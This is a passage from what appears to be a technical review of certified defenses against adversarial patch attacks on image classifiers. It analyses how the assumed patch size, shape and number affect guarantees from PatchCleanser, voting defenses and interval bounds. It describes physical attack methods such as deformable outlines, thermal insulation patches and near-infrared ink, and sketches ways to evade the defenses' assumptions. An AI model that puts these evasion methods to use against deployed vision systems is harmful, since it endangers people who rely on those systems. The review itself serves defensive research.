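*Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* also tests real attacks with patches 32, 64 and 96 pixels wide on 500 images from each dataset. The attack took 150 steps from each of 80 random starts per image. The researchers checked for an alert after every step and counted the defense as beaten if even one wrong label raised no alert. On ImageNet, the attack beat the older rule on more than a quarter of the images at every size. It beat HiCert on fewer than a fifth of the images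 at every size and on every dataset. The attack used the model's gradients but no knowledge of the defense, so an adaptive attack might do better on the images without certificates.

### The price of a generous estimate

A defender who is unsure of the patch size can assume a large one. Xiang and colleagues measured the effect by keeping the real patch at 32 by 32 pixels while raising the assumed area to as much as four times that size. Clean accuracy barely changed, but certified accuracy fell gradually.

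Overestimating the patch's area by a factor of four means assuming a patch of 64 by 64 pixels. PatchCleanser then uses the same masks and makes the same checks on the clean image as it would if the patch really were that size, so its certified accuracy should be the 46.1% in the table above, 16 points below the figure for a correct estimate. Xiang and colleagues call the impact of overestimation small, which is fair for clean accuracy but understates the drop in certified accuracy. They are right that the result still beats every earlier defense.

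Clean accuracy falls less because PatchCleanser's second round can correct an isolated mistake on a clean image. If one large mask hides a dog's face and the classifier predicts "cat", the defense can still return "dog", but the mistake prevents the image from being certified. With masks designed for a 112-pixel patch, clean accuracy is above 80% and certified accuracy is 20.5%, so about 60% of the test images are classified correctly without an attack but not certified.

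Underestimating the patch size invalidates the proof, so it makes sense to err on the high side. But in an uncropped image, halving the camera's distance to a patch doubles the patch's width and quadruples its area. A maximum set at four times the patch's area at 10 meters therefore leaves no margin at 5 meters.

Better training can recover some of the lost accuracy. Xiang and colleagues trained their networks on pictures with two random 128-pixel squares blanked out. This raised the certified accuracy of ResNet, a standard network, from 41.6% to 53.0% on ImageNet against patches covering 2% of the image. Their best network improved much less, from 59.4% to 62.1%, because it already classified masked images well.

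### Estimating the size from the image

Yang and colleagues object that a defender in the real world cannot know the patch size, so their Iterative Black-box Certified Defense (IBCD) tries to measure it from the image. "Black-box" here means that the defender knows neither the position nor the size of the patch. IBCD still assumes that the patch covers at most a quarter of the image, which on ImageNet is a square 112 pixels wide.

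The first stage searches for the size:

1. Start with masks large enough for the biggest allowed patch. If every masked copy gets the same label as the unmasked image, treat the image as clean and return a size of zero.
2. Otherwise, take each mask that changes the label and add every other mask of the same size on top, as in PatchCleanser's second round. If the label stays the same whatever the second mask hides, conclude that the masks are at least as large as the patch. Record this label as the true one.
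3. Shrink the masks and repeat the test.
4. Stop when no mask passes, or when one passes with a label other than the recorded one. The masks are now supposedly smaller than the patch, so return the previous size.

The second stage runs an existing certified defense, in the experiments PatchCleanser, with the estimated size.

In the ImageNet tests the estimates were too large. For a 30-pixel patch the average estimate was 51 pixels, and certified accuracy fell from 57.9% to 53.3%. For a 50-pixel patch the average was 85 pixels, and certified accuracy fell from 53.2% to 31.9%. For a 110-pixel patch it was 141 pixels, and certified accuracy fell from 22.0% to 9.6%. Clean accuracy never fell by as much as four points. On CIFAR-10, with a ResNet, the method estimated a 3-pixel patch at 9 pixels, and certified accuracy dropped from 20.6% to 0.8%.

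Part of the overestimate comes from the spacing of the masks, which are 40 pixels apart on ImageNet. At that spacing, one of the masks is guaranteed to cover the patch only if the patch is at least 39 pixels narrower than the mask. The proof assumes that a mask only needs to be as wide as the patch, which is true only when the masks are one pixel apart. Yang and colleagues widened the spacing because too few images could be certified with a narrower one to test the method properly.

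A more serious problem is inferring that the masks are smaller than the patch because they no longer pass the test. The proof assumes that a patch misleads the classifier whenever any of its pixels is visible. Yang and colleagues call this the strongest possible patch and test only patches of this kind. But such patches favor a method that measures size, because the test fails as soon as a mask leaves one pixel uncovered.

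An attacker doesn't have to use such a patch. A patch could be 100 pixels wide but have only its middle 40 pixels affect the label during the search. Any mask that hides the middle would then restore the correct label, so the search would keep shrinking its masks well below 100 pixels and return a size that is too small. The outer part of the patch could then interfere with the second stage, which uses masks of a different size in different positions. The patch would have to be harmless under the search's masks but harmful under the second stage's. Both sets of masks are public in the usual threat model, so an attacker could optimize for this, but an experiment would be needed to find out how often it works.

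Yang and colleagues calculated the certified accuracies by running PatchCleanser at the average estimated patch size, rounded up. The 53.3% for a 30-pixel patch is therefore the certified accuracy of PatchCleanser with the patch size fixed at 51 pixels, and it doesn't cover an image whose own estimate is too low.

The search can also go wrong at the start, because the label recorded in step 2 is certain to be correct only if the classifier recognizes the clean image under every pair of the largest masks. For such an image, PatchCleanser set to the maximum size would already return the correct label with a proof, so no estimate would be needed. For any other image, the search may record a wrong label or none. The argument therefore supports a certificate only for images that PatchCleanser could certify at the maximum size, which is about one in five images when that maximum is a quarter of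 the image. The higher figures for small patches depend on an estimate that the attacker can influence.

A voting defense returns the same label whatever patch size it assumes, so an attacker has no size estimate to manipulate. Yang and colleagues still count voting defenses among those that need to know the patch size.

### When the patch hides the object

A large enough patch can hide the whole object, and no classifier can be expected to name an object it can't see. Yang and colleagues give this as one reason for their limit of a quarter of the image, since some objects in the standard datasets are smaller than that. Xiang and colleagues tested PatchCleanser for patches of up to 192 by 192 pixels. At that size, the masks are 197 pixels wide, and every one of them hides the central 170 by 170 pixels. Clean accuracy was 0.1%, the same as random guessing among 1,000 classes.

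The limit is much lower for small objects. Xiang and colleagues show ImageNet pictures in which a 32-pixel square covers the whole object, and they find that certified accuracy is generally higher for larger objects. PatchCleanser also fails on some objects that the patch could not hide, because its masks for a 32-pixel patch are 64 pixels wide. Using more, smaller masks would help with these objects but would require more classifier runs. It would help much less with a 112-pixel patch, whose masks are only 18 pixels wider than the patch.

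Object size explains only part of the difference between classes. At the 2% patch size, Xiang and colleagues certify every test image of hamsters and African hunting dogs but only 4% of the images of Appenzellers, a Swiss dog breed. A likely reason is that other breeds among the 1,000 classes look very similar to Appenzellers, so a mask over a small part of the dog can hide the difference.

*Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* gives two examples that HiCert cannot certify even with a threshold of 0.9. One is a photograph of a combination lock. When a mask covers the dial, the classifier predicts "padlock" with 95% confidence, which is a reasonable description of what remains visible. The other shows a flagpole next to a church. When a mask covers the flag, the classifier predicts "church" with 96% confidence. In each picture, the mask leaves most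 of the scene visible and removes only the part that justified its label.

An attacker can also replace that part with something else. Painting in the left side of the 3 turns a 30 speed-limit sign into an 80, and if the paint is neat, the result looks the same as a genuine 80 sign. A recovery defense would have to output "30" for one picture and "80" for an identical one, so no recovery defense can certify both signs against a patch large enough to cover that strip, even with better training or more masks. A detection defense could maintain its guarantee by raising an alert on both, but then every genuine 80 sign would cause a false alarm.

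## Patch shape: squares, rectangles and irregular outlines

The width of a square patch determines its height and area, but this isn't true of other shapes. A strip of tape can have a tiny area and still stretch across the whole picture, and a certificate for squares may not apply to it.

### What fits inside a square

A certificate for a square also covers every shape that fits inside it, because the attacker may leave permitted pixels unchanged. A certificate for a 32-pixel square therefore covers any patch up to 32 pixels wide and 32 pixels high, measured along the edges of the image. It doesn't cover a circle of the same area, which has a diameter of about 36 pixels, or the same square tilted by 45 degrees, which is about 45 pixels wide and high. To allow for any tilt, a defender has to certify squares of about twice the area.

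Thin shapes have the largest gap between a patch's area and the area of the smallest upright square that contains it. A one-pixel-wide diagonal line from corner to corner of a 224×224 image changes 224 of 50,176 pixels, or 0.45%, less than a quarter as many as the standard 2% patch. But the smallest upright square that contains the line is the whole image, and no useful classifier can be certified against an attacker who can replace the whole image.

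PatchCleanser's masks have the same problem. A mask 64 pixels wide hides at most 64 of the diagonal's 224 pixels, so no single mask covers the line and the proof doesn't apply. An attack with such a line might still fail, because on a road sign 70 centimeters across that fills the frame, one pixel corresponds to about 3 millimeters, and slight blur in the photograph would mix the line with its surroundings.

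### Bars and bands

For a voting defense, the direction of a long patch can matter more than its area. Levine and Feizi's defense uses vertical bands 4 pixels wide. A 32-pixel-wide CIFAR-10 image has 32 of these bands, and a patch p pixels wide touches p + 3 of them, whatever its height. A bar 5 pixels wide and as tall as the image has 160 pixels but touches only 8 bands, the same number as a 5-by-5 square, so the certificate for the square also covers the bar.

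A horizontal bar across the image touches every band, even if it is only one pixel high. A bar of that height only 14 pixels long touches 17 of the 32 bands, which is a majority, so the method can't certify any image against it. The standard square is larger, at 25 pixels.

Horizontal bands would handle this bar but fail against a vertical one. Square blocks are less sensitive to direction. If the blocks are 10 pixels wide, a one-pixel bar across the image touches 320 of the 1,024 blocks, so the defense could still certify an image with a large enough lead. The diagonal line touches 608, again a majority.

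### Certifying other shapes with a network trained on squares

Chiang and colleagues tested other shapes with a method that takes the patch's outline as an input. Their certificate uses interval bound propagation, which tracks the range of values that each number in a network can take. For a given patch position, the method assigns the full range from 0 to 1 to every pixel inside the patch and keeps the actual value of every pixel outside it. It then computes the resulting ranges layer by layer. If the correct label's score is certain to exceed every other score, nothing the attacker puts there can change the answer. The method certifies an image if this holds at every position.

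This calculation does not require a square patch. Chiang and colleagues trained networks against square patches, then ran the certificate again with the ranges on other shapes. The table gives certified accuracies for patches of 16 and 25 pixels.

| Dataset | Pixels | Square | Rectangle | Line | Diamond | Parallelogram |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 16 | 69.4% | 55.4% | 46.7% | 68.1% | 70.2% |
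| MNIST | 25 | 59.7% | 50.9% | 32.4% | 53.6% | 55.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 16 | 36.9% | 29.0% | 32.1% | 35.7% | 36.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 25 | 30.3% | 25.1% | 29.0% | 30.1% | 30.7% |

Chiang and colleagues describe the transfer to other shapes as surprisingly good, which mostly holds for diamonds and parallelograms. Although training never included lines, a 25-pixel line causes a drop of only 1.3 points on CIFAR-10. On MNIST, the drop is 27 points, likely because the line nearly spans a 28-pixel digit image and can erase or add a stroke. Chiang and colleagues report a loss of at most 6% on CIFAR-10, but their figures for 16-pixel rectangles show a drop of 7.9 points.

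The rectangle column doesn't isolate the effect of shape, because Chiang and colleagues tried several widths and heights, some with slightly more pixels than the square, and reported the worst result. The other shapes have exactly as many pixels as the square, so area can't explain the fall for lines on MNIST.

The 32.4% comes from a new certificate for lines, and an image that passed only the test for squares is not certified against lines. Each column assumes that the defender knows the patch's shape in advance. If the attacker can choose any of the five shapes, an image must pass all five tests, so at most 32.4% of the MNIST images could be certified against 25-pixel patches.

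### Six rectangles that contain all the others

A defender who doesn't know the patch's shape needs one certificate that covers many shapes. In *PatchCleanser*, Xiang and colleagues build one that covers all upright rectangles occupying at most 1% of a 224-by-224-pixel image. There are thousands of these, from strips one pixel high and 224 wide to squares of 22 by 22. Making masks for each would be impractical, but every rectangle fits inside at least one of six somewhat larger ones, so masks for those six are enough.

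One percent of the image is 501.76 pixels, so a permitted patch has a height times width of at most 501. Take the patches between 6 and 12 pixels high. The widest of them is 6 pixels high, and 501/6 is 83.5, so none is wider than 83 pixels. Every patch in this group therefore fits inside a rectangle 12 pixels high and 83 wide. The same step works for the other heights:

| Height of the patch | Greatest possible width | Rectangle that contains the group (height × width) | Share of the image |
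|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 224 | 5 × 224 | 2.2% |
| 6 to 12 | 83 | 12 × 83 | 2.0% |
| 13 to 23 | 38 | 23 × 38 | 1.7% |
| 24 to 39 | 20 | 39 × 20 | 1.6% |
| 40 to 84 | 12 | 84 × 12 | 2.0% |
| 85 to 224 | 5 | 224 × 5 | 2.2% |

Every possible height is in the table, which completes the proof. The defender generates masks for each of the six rectangles and combines them into one covering mask set. The two rounds of masking and their proof then work as before.

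Xiang and colleagues compared certified accuracy against square and rectangular patches on 500 random images from each dataset. On ImageNet, it was 68.2% against a 1% square and 49.8% against any 1% rectangle. It fell from 92.6% to 82.6% on CIFAR-10, and from 96.6% to 91.8% on ImageNette, an easier subset of ImageNet with ten classes. Clean accuracy on ImageNet rose slightly, from 84.2% to 85.4%, a difference of six images. Xiang and colleagues suggest that a wrong minority label is less likely to survive the second round when there are more masked predictions to contradict it.

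The masks for long strips probably account for much of the loss. With six mask positions in each direction, PatchCleanser's formulas give a mask 55 pixels wide for a 22-pixel square, and two such masks hide at most 12% of the image. For the 5 × 224 strip, the masks are 41 pixels high and run the full width. Two of them can hide 37% of the image, and the classifier must still classify it correctly. The six rectangles also require more checks. At this setting they need 156 masks, or 12,246 combinations of one or two masks, compared with 666 combinations for a single square.

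This proof covers upright rectangles and anything that fits inside them. The diagonal line is still outside the guarantee, although it has fewer than half of the permitted 501 pixels. A defender could add slanted masks, since the definition of a covering mask set doesn't require masks to be rectangular. But if the attacker may use any connected outline of up to 501 pixels, the number of shapes becomes unmanageable. For example, a plus sign made from one full row and one full column has only 447 pixels, and a ring around the object may need even fewer. If the attacker could also use separate pixels, this would be a sparse attack.

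### Why PatchGuard's results barely depended on shape

The drop of 18 points on ImageNet seems to conflict with an earlier result. In the *PatchGuard* paper, Xiang and colleagues tried nine rectangular patches of nearly equal area and concluded that certified accuracy depended largely on the number of pixels in the patch, not on its shape. Certified accuracy across the nine ranged from 78.0% to 80.7% on ImageNette and from 11.7% to 15.3% on ImageNet.

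PatchGuard's setting was much easier, because the defender knew the exact height and width of the patch each time and fitted the defense to them. PatchCleanser's 49.8% is for an attacker who may pick any rectangle after seeing the defense. An image counts toward that figure only if it passes with the masks for all six containing rectangles together, so it loses its certificate if it fails on even one combination of masks.

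PatchGuard's rectangles were also fairly compact. The longest was 9 times as long as it was wide, while PatchCleanser's family includes strips 224 times as long as they are wide. Counting the local features that a patch can corrupt shows the effect of length more clearly. With receptive fields 17 pixels wide that start 8 pixels apart, a patch p pixels wide reaches (p + 16)/8 features in that direction, rounded up. The table gives these counts for the tested patches, along with the reported ImageNet results for both orientations.

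| Patch | Pixels | Features reached | Certified accuracy | Same patch turned by 90 degrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 × 48 | 2,304 | 64 | 14.2% | (same) |
| 40 × 56 | 2,240 | 63 | 14.4% | 14.7% |
| 32 × 72 | 2,304 | 66 | 13.4% | 14.2% |
| 24 × 88 | 2,112 | 65 | 14.2% | 15.3% |
| 16 × 144 | 2,304 | 80 | 11.7% | 13.7% |

Four of the five shapes reach nearly the same number of features, but the longest reaches 80 and has the lowest accuracy in both orientations. So pixel count is a good guide for compact rectangles but not for thin ones. A bar one pixel high across a 224-pixel image would reach 78 features, more than the 48×48-pixel square, which has ten times as many pixels.

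### Optimizing the outline with rays

A certificate has to cover every outline in the region set, whether or not unusual outlines help attackers. Most patch attacks fix the outline and optimize only the content. Chen, Li and colleagues (2022) optimize both in *Shape Matters*. Their Deformable Patch Attack defines the outline by a center point and a set of rays, normally 36, spaced at equal angles. Joining the ends of the rays gives a polygon, and changing a ray's length moves that part of the outline in or out.

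To improve the ray lengths by following gradients, the attacker has to know how a small change in one ray affects the classifier. Take a pixel C in the wedge between two neighboring rays. The line from the center O through C meets the edge of the polygon at a point D, and C is inside the patch if the ratio |CO|/|DO| is less than 1. A strict inside-or-outside test has no useful derivative, so Chen and colleagues use a smooth approximation:

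M(C) = (tanh(λ(|CO|/|DO| − 1)) + 1) / 2, with λ = −100.

M is close to 1 inside the patch and close to 0 outside, with a steep slope at the edge. For the first 70 of its 100 steps, the attack changes both the ray lengths and the pixel values. It then holds the outline fixed, rounds M to 0 or 1 and improves only the pixel values.

Larger patches are generally stronger, so the attack needs to limit the patch's area. Chen and colleagues add a penalty whenever the patch exceeds a chosen share of the image. They report in the appendix that the patch keeps growing without this penalty.

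The clearest evidence about shape comes from an experiment that used only plain white patches. Patches with optimized outlines, limited to about 3% of the image, made ResNet-152, a standard classifier, misclassify 23.6% of 1,000 ImageNet pictures. White circles and squares covering 3.0% of the image caused misclassification in only 1.3% to 3.3% of the pictures. The successful optimized patches were smaller, averaging 2.4% of the image, so the gain came from the outline, not from extra area.

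Chen and colleagues filled in the dents in each patch's outline by replacing it with its convex hull, the shape a rubber band would form around it. The resulting patches were larger but less effective, covering 5.7% of the image on average and fooling the classifier on 5.0% of images.

A typical white patch made under the 2% limit would not fit inside the standard 2% square, even though it has less area. Any square that contains a patch must also contain the patch's convex hull. These patches averaged 1.6% of the image, but their hulls averaged 4.1%.

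The outline adds much less once the attacker can optimize the content as well. When patches were limited to 0.5% of the image, deformable patches fooled ResNet-152 on 52.2% of the pictures, and the best fixed shape did so on 44.8%. At a 3% limit, the rates were nearly equal, at 97.9% and 97.8%, because the fixed shape already succeeded almost every time. The deformable patches used less area in both comparisons, so these small gains also come from shape.

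Against defenses, the advantage was smaller still. With a 2% limit, the attack raised PatchGuard's error rate to 32.7%, compared with 31.3% for the best fixed shape and 24.8% without an attack. For De-randomized Smoothing, the figures were 13.4%, 13.3% and 7.8%, so the attack beat the best fixed shape by one picture in 1,000. Chen and colleagues found similarly small gains against two empirical defenses. They did not test a masking defense like PatchCleanser, whose proof depends on the width and height of the patch.

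*BadPatch* (2024), which uses an image generator to make natural-looking patches, found that square patches were more effective than irregular ones. This is consistent with the white-patch experiment. An irregular outline seems to help when the attacker has optimized it against the model, but there is no reason to expect other irregular outlines to help.

Chen and colleagues also printed patches covering about 5% of the image, placed them next to objects and photographed the scenes with a phone. The classifier got 16% of the 50 original photographs wrong. With deformable patches, it got 60% wrong from the front but only 40% and 44% from 30 degrees to either side, because the camera angle distorts the outline. Two fixed-shape attacks produced error rates of 34% and 44% from the front. Plain white deformable patches produced an error rate of 30%, or seven more errors than without a patch.

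### Smooth outlines for physical attacks

The polygons in the Deformable Patch Attack can be spiky and hard to cut out. *Unified Adversarial Patch for Cross-modal Attacks in the Physical World* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2023) uses smoother outlines to hide pedestrians from an ordinary camera and a thermal camera at once. Printed patterns don't show up in thermal images, so the attack relies on shape. The patch is a piece of insulating material that appears white in ordinary images and blocks body heat from the thermal camera.

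The outline is a Catmull-Rom spline, a smooth curve that passes through a ring of anchor points. The attacker can move these points in two dimensions instead of only along a ray. The curve between two neighboring anchors depends on those two and the next one on either side. To stop the outline from crossing itself, Wei and colleagues confine each anchor to its own wedge. They also keep the anchors outside a small inner circle and within a border on the person's body.

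The attacker needs only the confidence scores that the two detectors give for the person. The search uses differential evolution, which starts from a population of circles, combines and alters them, and keeps the changes that work better. It scores each outline by its effect on whichever detector it has fooled less, because the attack fails if either camera's detector still finds the person. The reported success rates are 73.33% against YOLOv3 and 69.17% against Faster R-CNN.

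It is harder to say here whether shape or area made the difference. The wedges, circle and border limit where each anchor can go, but unlike the Deformable Patch Attack, the method has no penalty on total area. The search starts from circles and can enlarge them, and a larger sheet of insulation blocks more heat whatever its outline. A success rate alone can't separate these effects, so we would have to compare each optimized outline with a plain circle of the same area in the same place.

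An extended version of the work, *Unified Adversarial Patch for Visible-Infrared Cross-modal Attacks in the Physical World* (2023), addresses the weakness at oblique angles. It distorts each candidate outline as a change of camera angle would and searches for the one that loses the least effectiveness. The paper reports success rates above 80% against several detectors. This search makes the outline more reliable but doesn't limit its size, so the same doubt about area applies.

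*Human-Imperceptible Physical Adversarial Attack for NIR Face Recognition Models* (2025) attacks near-infrared face recognition with ink patches. It combines the two ways of drawing an outline, setting each corner by its distance and angle from a center and joining the corners with smooth curves called B-splines. It does this partly because freely placed corners could make the patches too large. The attack optimizes the shapes and positions of several patches together, so its overall success doesn't show how much shape contributes either.

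*Unleashing the Representational Power of Fourier Shapes for Attacking Infrared Object Detection* (2026) argues that earlier methods had to trade off flexible outlines against effective optimization, and it criticizes differential evolution as inefficient. To make the search for outlines more efficient, it proposes Fourier shapes, which build an outline from waves of different frequencies. How an attacker draws the outline doesn't affect a certificate based on upright squares, which gives the same protection against smooth and spiky outlines of the same width and height.

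## Patch number: from one patch to several

An attacker can also go outside the patch budget by adding a second patch instead of enlarging or reshaping the first. Attacks with several patches predate all certified patch defenses. In 2018, Eykholt and colleagues fooled traffic-sign recognition with small stickers on a stop sign. In *PatchGuard*, Xiang and colleagues cite those stickers as an example of an effective patch attack, although their defense assumes that all changed pixels lie in one connected region.

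The ink attack on near-infrared face recognition also uses several patches. The ink is invisible to the eye but absorbs near-infrared light, so painted skin looks dark to the camera. The attack's search uses only the identity scores that the recognition system returns, and keeps the patches on areas such as the cheeks and forehead, away from the eyes and mouth. *Human-Imperceptible Physical Adversarial Attack for NIR Face Recognition Models* reports an average success rate of 82.46% in physical tests, compared with 64.18% for an earlier attack that used printed eyeglasses.

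The two attacks differ in material, position and shape as well as number, so the comparison doesn't show how much the extra patches help. To isolate their effect, an experiment would have to compare one patch with several patches of the same total area on the same model. The effect of a second patch on a proof is easier to work out.

### Two patches against a one-patch proof

None of PatchCleanser's 36 masks for a 32-pixel square covers both of two opposite corners of the image. If an attacker puts a 16-pixel square in each corner of such a pair, using only half the permitted area, every masked copy still shows at least one patch and the proof doesn't apply.

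If each patch can force the same wrong label on its own, all 36 masked copies get that label, and PatchCleanser returns it after the first round without detecting the attack. Each patch covers only 0.5% of the image, but in the tests by Chen and colleagues described earlier, one fixed-shape patch of about that size fooled an undefended classifier on 44.8% of the pictures. The success rate would probably be lower with two patches, because it is harder to make both force the same wrong label.

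Distance matters here as much as number. Two 16-pixel squares side by side fit inside one 32-pixel square, and the one-patch proof covers them.

In a voting defense, each patch can change its own group of votes. K patches p pixels wide can touch up to K(p + b − 1) bands of width b. The earlier CIFAR-10 image has 25 votes for "dog" and 6 for "cat", with bands 4 pixels wide. One 5-by-5 patch touches 8 bands and leaves "dog" ahead by 17 to 14. Two 3-by-3 patches have fewer pixels (18 instead of 25), but in different columns they can touch 12 bands, and then "cat" wins by 18 to 13. If one is directly below the other, they touch the same 6 bands and "dog" still wins.

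A more refined vote count can depend on the one-patch assumption in a second way. *PatchGuard* gives an example with eleven votes in a row, in which every third vote is wrong:

correct, correct, wrong, correct, correct, wrong, correct, correct, wrong, correct, correct.

The patch can change three votes. The correct label leads 8 to 3, so the simple count gives no certificate, because three changed votes could make it lose 5 to 6. But a single patch can only change three neighboring votes, and any three neighbors include one that is already wrong, so at worst the correct label still wins 6 to 5. Xiang and colleagues use this limit to certify images that Levine and Feizi's method can't. If two patches could change three votes in separate places, the correct label could lose, so the extra certificates are valid only against one patch.

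### Masks in combinations

PatchCleanser's proof extends to several patches with little change. A mask in a covering mask set can have separate parts, so Xiang and colleagues build a new set from all combinations of K of the original masks, where K is the number of patches. With two patches, one mask hides the first and another hides the second, so their combination hides both. The two rounds of masking then work as before, using each combination as a single mask.

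For certification, each mask in a pair is now a combination of K original masks, so the classifier has to be right under every combination of 2K original masks. The table gives the counts for 36 masks. A combination may repeat a mask, which doesn't change the image, so there are fewer different masked images than combinations.

| Patches | Masked images in the first round | Masks at once for certification | Combinations, with repetition | Different masked images, at most |
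|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 | 2 | 666 | 666 |
| 2 | 666 | 4 | 82,251 | 66,711 |
| 3 | 7,806 | 6 | 4,496,388 | 2,391,495 |

Going from one patch to two therefore multiplies the certification work by about 100. For ImageNet's validation images, the 38 to 40 hours mentioned earlier would become more than five months. In practice the check would take less time, because it stops checking an image at the first wrong label.

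Clean images take longer to process too. Xiang and colleagues measured 672 milliseconds per image with 36 masks on one graphics processor. With 666 masked copies in the first round, a clean image would take about 12 seconds if the time grows in proportion to the number of copies. Several processors could share the work.

In the worst case, prediction takes the same 66,711 runs, but *PatchCleanser* describes an alternative to the second round, called challenger masking, that avoids this. When two masks give different labels, the defense applies both at once and discards any mask whose own label differs from the combined one. It repeats this until only one label remains. On a certified image, the mask that hides the patch is never discarded, because adding another mask doesn't change its label. The number of runs grows in proportion to the number of masks instead of its square. Certified accuracy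 stays the same, but clean accuracy is slightly lower. Challenger masking doesn't reduce the number of runs needed for certification.

Xiang and colleagues tested the extension on 500 random images from each of three datasets. They compared two squares of 1% each with one square of 2%, so the attacker had about the same number of pixels in both cases.

| Dataset | Certified accuracy, one 2% square | Certified accuracy, two 1% squares |
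|---|---|---|
| ImageNette | 95.6% | 89.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 91.2% | 76.6% |
| ImageNet | 63.2% | 45.8% |

The loss on ImageNet is 87 of the 500 images. PatchCleanser's formulas give masks 55 pixels wide for a 1% square. Four of these masks can hide 24% of the picture, while two masks for the 2% square hide at most 16%. Four masks can also cover several important parts of an object at once, such as a dog's head and legs.

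Splitting the patch in two lowers PatchCleanser's certified accuracy about as much as making the patch much bigger. Its certified accuracy is 45.8% against two small squares and 46.1% against a single 64-pixel square, which has four times the area of the standard patch.

A certificate against two 1% squares doesn't imply the usual certificate against one 2% square, because two 22-pixel squares can't cover a 32-pixel square. A defender who wants to allow for either attack has to certify each image against both. An image that fails one of the checks has no guarantee against an attacker who can choose between the two attacks.

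Zhou and colleagues report more recent figures, using a network from PatchCURE. Their strongest certificate requires the correct label under every set of four masks, as PatchCleanser's two-patch extension does. On ImageNet, 63.5% of images pass PatchCURE's check against one 16-pixel patch, and 38.7% pass the four-mask check against two. For 32-pixel patches, the figures are 53.4% and 15.6%. The second patch is as large as the first, so the total patch area doubles.

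Zhou and colleagues could not certify any images against two patches 48 pixels wide or larger with either PatchCURE or VOT, the voting defense they tested. VOT's bands are 19 pixels wide, so two 48-pixel patches can touch 2 × (48 + 19 − 1), or 132, of the 224 bands. That is a majority, so the patches could overturn even a unanimous vote. Two 39-pixel patches would be enough by the same calculation.

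### Merging the patches into one region

*PatchGuard* suggests a simpler approach, treating several patches as one larger patch that contains them all. The existing proof then applies without extra combinations, regardless of the number of patches.

Covering several patches with one rectangle works if the patches are close together. Suppose two 22-pixel patches are side by side, 10 pixels apart. A rectangle 54 pixels wide and 22 high contains both and covers 2.4% of a 224-pixel image. If the patches are at opposite ends of the same row, the rectangle is 224 pixels wide and covers 9.8%. If they are in opposite corners, the rectangle is the whole image, and no useful certificate is possible. The ink patches on a face have a similar problem, because any rectangle that contains a forehead patch and patches on both cheeks also contains most of the features that identify the person.

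Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that the merged region can be too large and suggest removing a fixed number of the strongest individual features, wherever they are, instead of a connected group. With the receptive fields described earlier, a 22-pixel patch reaches 25 features, so the defense would have to remove 50 for two such patches, compared with 36 for one 32-pixel patch.

The bound on evidence for a wrong label stays the same, but the bound for the correct label gets worse, so provable accuracy falls. Removing a connected group of features takes evidence for the correct label from only one part of the image, whereas removing features that need not be connected can take its strongest evidence from anywhere. Xiang and colleagues leave better ways of combining features to future work, and they note that patches far apart are more like a sparse attack than the problem they set out to solve.

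### When the pixels can be anywhere

In a sparse attack, every changed pixel can be a separate patch. A 2-by-2 square has 961 possible positions in a CIFAR-10 image, but there are about 45 billion ways to choose four pixels. Counting the bands that the changed pixels touch doesn't help much either, because a few well-spaced pixels can touch most bands.

Chiang and colleagues avoid listing the positions by changing only the first step of their interval calculation. Each number in a network's first layer is a weighted sum of pixels. Pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so changing one pixel can move the sum by at most the size of that pixel's weight. If the attacker may change k pixels, the sum can move by at most the total of the k largest weights, ignoring their signs:

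upper bound = original sum + total of the k largest weights,
lower bound = original sum − total of the k largest weights.

For example, if the weights are 0.5, −0.4, 0.3 and 0.1 and the attacker may change two pixels, the sum can rise or fall by at most 0.9. The ranges then pass through the remaining layers as usual, so one calculation covers every choice of pixels.

The method chooses the worst k pixels separately for each sum, but a real attacker has to use the same k pixels for all of them, so the calculated ranges are wider than any attack could produce. This probably hurts convolutional networks most, because each of their first-layer sums covers only a small window, and the bound in effect allows k changes in every window at once. Chiang and colleagues enlarged the windows from 3 by 3 pixels to 11 by 11 to tighten the ranges, but a fully connected network, whose first-layer sums each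 cover the whole image, still did much better. For four changed pixels on MNIST, the fully connected network certified 90.8% of the images and the convolutional network 75.9%. For ten pixels on CIFAR-10, the figures were 25.6% and 13.8%.

Randomized ablation is Levine and Feizi's earlier defense, which takes votes on random samples of pixels. Suppose the classifier sees m of an image's N pixels and the attacker has changed k. The chance that a sample contains none of the changed pixels is

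C(N − k, m) / C(N, m),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The positions of the changed pixels don't appear in this formula. In the earlier example of four visible pixels in an 8-by-8 image, the 46% chance of seeing part of a 3-by-3 patch is therefore the same for nine scattered pixels. It is 23% for four changed pixels and 6% for one.

Only samples that contain a changed pixel can change their votes, so the leading label's share of the vote can fall by at most the chance that a sample contains one, and a rival's share can rise by at most the same amount. In this example, the leading label must be ahead by more than 47 percentage points to be safe against four changed pixels, and by more than 93 to be safe against nine. Because the shares are estimates, the certificate holds only with high probability.

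Chiang and colleagues compared the two methods in 2020. The table gives certified accuracies.

| Dataset | Changed pixels | Interval bounds | Randomized ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1 | 96.0% | 90.3% |
| MNIST | 4 | 90.8% | 79.1% |
| MNIST | 10 | 86.8% | 29.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 40.0% | 68.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4 | 31.2% | 61.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 25.6% | 45.0% |

Interval bounds do better than randomized ablation on the simple digits and worse on photographs. Their clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 37% to 48%, compared with 78.3% for randomized ablation, which used a much larger network. The comparison also favors interval bounds somewhat. Their clean accuracy changes from row to row, which suggests that a separate network was trained for each number of pixels, while randomized ablation used one model for all three numbers.

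A sparse certificate is useful against patches because it assumes a limit only on their total area, so the defender doesn't have to guess their shape or number. For example, an image certified against any ten changed pixels is also certified against two 2-by-2 patches or a ten-pixel line. But ten pixels are only about 1% of a CIFAR-10 image, and the usual 5-by-5 patch has 25.

### Certifying an image that already has a patch

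Even when the attacker uses only one patch, the number of patches matters if the defender wants to certify a received image rather than a clean test image. The defense must then give the same answer after every possible one-patch change to that received image.

If a patch changes the label of a certified image, PatchCleanser's check always fails, because the mask that hides the patch restores the correct label, which disagrees with the label of the unmasked image.

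Certifying the received image means allowing for one more patch on top of the one it already has, so some of the images to consider differ from the clean original by two patches. The two-patch version of PatchCleanser doesn't solve this problem. It guarantees that a clean image keeps its label when an attacker adds two patches. But for a received image, it still checks whether the masked copies get the same label as the unmasked image, and the mask that hides the patch again makes the labels disagree.

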